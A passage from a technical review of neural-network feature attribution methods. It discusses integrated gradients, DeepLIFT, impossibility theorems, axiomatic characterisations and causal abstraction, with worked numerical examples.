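which always have the same output. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. The difference isn't arbitrary. In $g$, the first unit subtracts the 1 from $x_1$ before $x_2$ has any effect, so it passes on exactly 2. In $f$, the subtraction happens in the final unit, whose threshold reduces the effect of both inputs. For a description of the function, DeepLIFT's disagreement with itself is a fault. For a description of the steps, it is at least a clue.

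Scoring the inputs and describing the network's internal steps are better treated as separate tasks. The input scores can satisfy implementation invariance, while a separate account of the internal steps, such as an attribution graph, need not. Researchers can't defend a method by its implementation invariance and then present its scores as a description of the network's reasoning.

People also apply the axiom of implementation invariance to networks it doesn't cover. *Signal or noise?* trained electrocardiogram classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and found that their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study cites the axiom as a reason to expect similar maps, but the axiom concerns networks with identical outputs on every input, and two networks can both be highly accurate without meeting that condition. The result is a good reason not to treat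 one network's map as a discovery about hearts, but it doesn't show that the attribution methods violated the axiom.

### The impossibility theorems

Many users want to know what would happen if they changed a feature slightly. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at answering such questions.

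The idea behind the result needs only one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. There is only one feature, so completeness requires its score to be $1 - 0 = 1$ for both functions. But raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8, because $g$ rises to 2 halfway between the baseline and the input and then falls.

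Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "the output will rise" with probability $p$. The user is then right for $f$ with probability $p$ and for $g$ with probability $1-p$. These two probabilities add up to 1 for every $p$, just as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin. Calculating the score more accurately can't help, because it is already exact.

Besides completeness, the argument has three premises. The question must concern the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that bend between the neighbourhood and the baseline, a condition neural networks easily meet. The method must also be linear, which extends the argument to models with many inputs whose separate effects add up. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the result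 to describing local behaviour, identifying spurious features and recourse, which means finding a change that would reverse an unwelcome decision.

*Sum-of-Parts* seems too dismissive in calling the result unsurprising on the grounds that nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly nonlinear model. A single bend was enough to reverse the answer here, and people routinely read a large positive score as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output.

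Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task concretely and then test it by evaluating the model repeatedly, which can beat many complex attribution methods. In the example, two evaluations of each function are enough to answer the question. To find out whether any change within some range would reverse a decision, one can sample changes at random. If 5% of the possible changes would reverse it, 59 samples will include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. But when there are many features, such changes may be far rarer than 5%, and random sampling then needs many more model evaluations.

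The theorems show that scores can be uninformative, but not that they usually are for trained networks. They don't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and correctly gives 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, although it can mislead about larger changes. The score of 1 is still correct as a measure of how much the output differs from the baseline output. The theorems also concern only the network's function, so they aren't evidence for or against any claim about its internal steps.

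Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, but the result limits what a user can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which isn't quite accurate.

### Do the axioms leave any choice?

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that any method satisfying three common axioms must resemble gradient times input. The axioms are completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity, and the rule that a feature with no effect on the function always gets zero.

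Their proof begins with a function of one feature. The other features have no effect on it, so they get zero, and completeness then gives the whole change in output to the remaining feature. Next, take any smooth function $f$ and split it into its tangent at some point $x_0$ and a remainder $R$. The tangent is a sum of one-feature functions, so the axioms fix its scores completely. By linearity,

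$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0)\odot(x - x') + \phi(x, R).$$

With $x_0 = x$, the first term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline $x'$. To limit the second term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict each of the $d$ inputs to values between 0 and 1. They also assume that changing the function by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere changes the scores by at most $L\varepsilon$. Then

$$\lVert \phi(x, R)\rVert_2 \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

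where $M$ is the largest curvature of $f$ (formally, the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives). The bound holds because the remainder can't exceed $dM/2$ anywhere in that range. If $f$ is linear, $M$ is zero and every such method gives exactly the same scores.

For a curved function, the bound can be loose. The product $x_1x_2$ has $M = 1$ and $d = 2$, and for Shapley values at (1, 1) the smallest possible $L$ is 2. The theorem therefore allows a gap of up to 2, although the function's output only ranges from 0 to 1. The actual gap, between (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71, rounded to two decimals.

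The assumption about $L$ also excludes integrated gradients. The function $0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ never differs from zero by more than 0.01, but is so steep that integrated gradients gives (10, −10) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Raising the frequency makes the scores arbitrarily large, so no $L$ works. Integrated gradients does satisfy a similar bound, but for a different reason. The curvature limits how much the slope along the path can differ from the slope at the input, so the gap is at most $M\sqrt d/2$. For the product, this bound is 0.71, which equals the actual gap.

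Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks. But narrower smoothing makes the bends sharper, so $M$ grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original. The bound is then uninformative for $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, where gradient times input and integrated gradients disagree at (1, 1). The theorem is better read as showing that these methods agree where a network is nearly linear. It only weakly supports the suggestion that known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

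Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, for which one can decide directly what the scores should be. Sums of such functions approximate any continuous model, so the scores for boxes determine the scores for the model. With their choice for two inputs, the score of the first is

$$\phi_1(x, f) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, t)\,dt,$$

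the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and the other input varies uniformly. More generally, a method of this kind is always a weighted total of the model's outputs, and choosing a method means choosing the weights.

At (1, 1) this gives (0.5, 0.5) for the product and (1, 1) for the minimum, so it distinguishes the two functions, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values give them the same attributions. But because the other axioms are dropped, a network that outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs also gets (0.5, 0.5), the same as the product, although neither input affects its output. The framework makes the user's choice explicit but provides no way to determine which choice is right, which fits Sarpong and Commey's view that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

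### A stricter standard

If scores can't describe a computation, researchers can instead propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this test. Researchers assign each variable in the algorithm a group of neurons and a rule for translating those neurons' activations into the variable's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding effects.

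The main test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input but replace one group's activations with their values from a run on a source input, as in activation patching. They then make the matching replacement in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. If the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The result for the first pair is then replaced with the one from a source input that starts with a square and a triangle. The algorithm now treats both pairs as mismatched, so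 its answer becomes "true". If the network implements this algorithm, its answer must change too.

Three shapes give 81 possible inputs. Replacing a single result gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both results from different sources gives 531,441. A small network with hand-chosen weights passes every test. For a trained network, whose weights can't be interpreted by inspection, the researchers had to learn a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates to line them up with the algorithm's variables. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues with extending this search to large language models.

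A list of four scores, one for each shape, cannot show that the network compares within the pairs first. Geiger and colleagues accordingly classify LIME and integrated gradients as behavioural methods, which treat the network as a chain of two variables, an input and an output. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, likewise presents integrated gradients as a way to compute causal effects. Attribution therefore fits within the theory, but only supports claims about what the output depends on.

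Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than a deletion test, but it still depends on assumptions the user chooses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. A powerful enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Most studies allow only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. High accuracy is evidence that the network implements the algorithm only as far as that restriction is justified.

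### Answering a stated question

The opposing view is that most users need an answer to a practical question, not the algorithm, and that an attribution is good enough if it helps them find that answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which failed to combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. Integrated gradients ignores implementation by design, but it exposed this implementation error because the error affected the function the network computes. Odd scores were enough to prompt an investigation, whether or not they described the network's steps.

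Barez and colleagues similarly recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing. They consider analysis of the mechanism necessary for detecting intentions that the outputs don't reveal, verifying that a capability is absent, or giving guarantees beyond the inputs tested. Such analysis also takes much more computation and researchers' time.

The practical view is convincing when one can answer the question by changing the input and rerunning the network. If an applicant asks whether a larger deposit would have led the bank to approve the loan, one more run of the bank's model is enough to find out, and attribution scores are useful mainly for deciding which changes to try first. The view is much less convincing when an auditor asks whether the model would behave the same way in circumstances nobody has thought to test.
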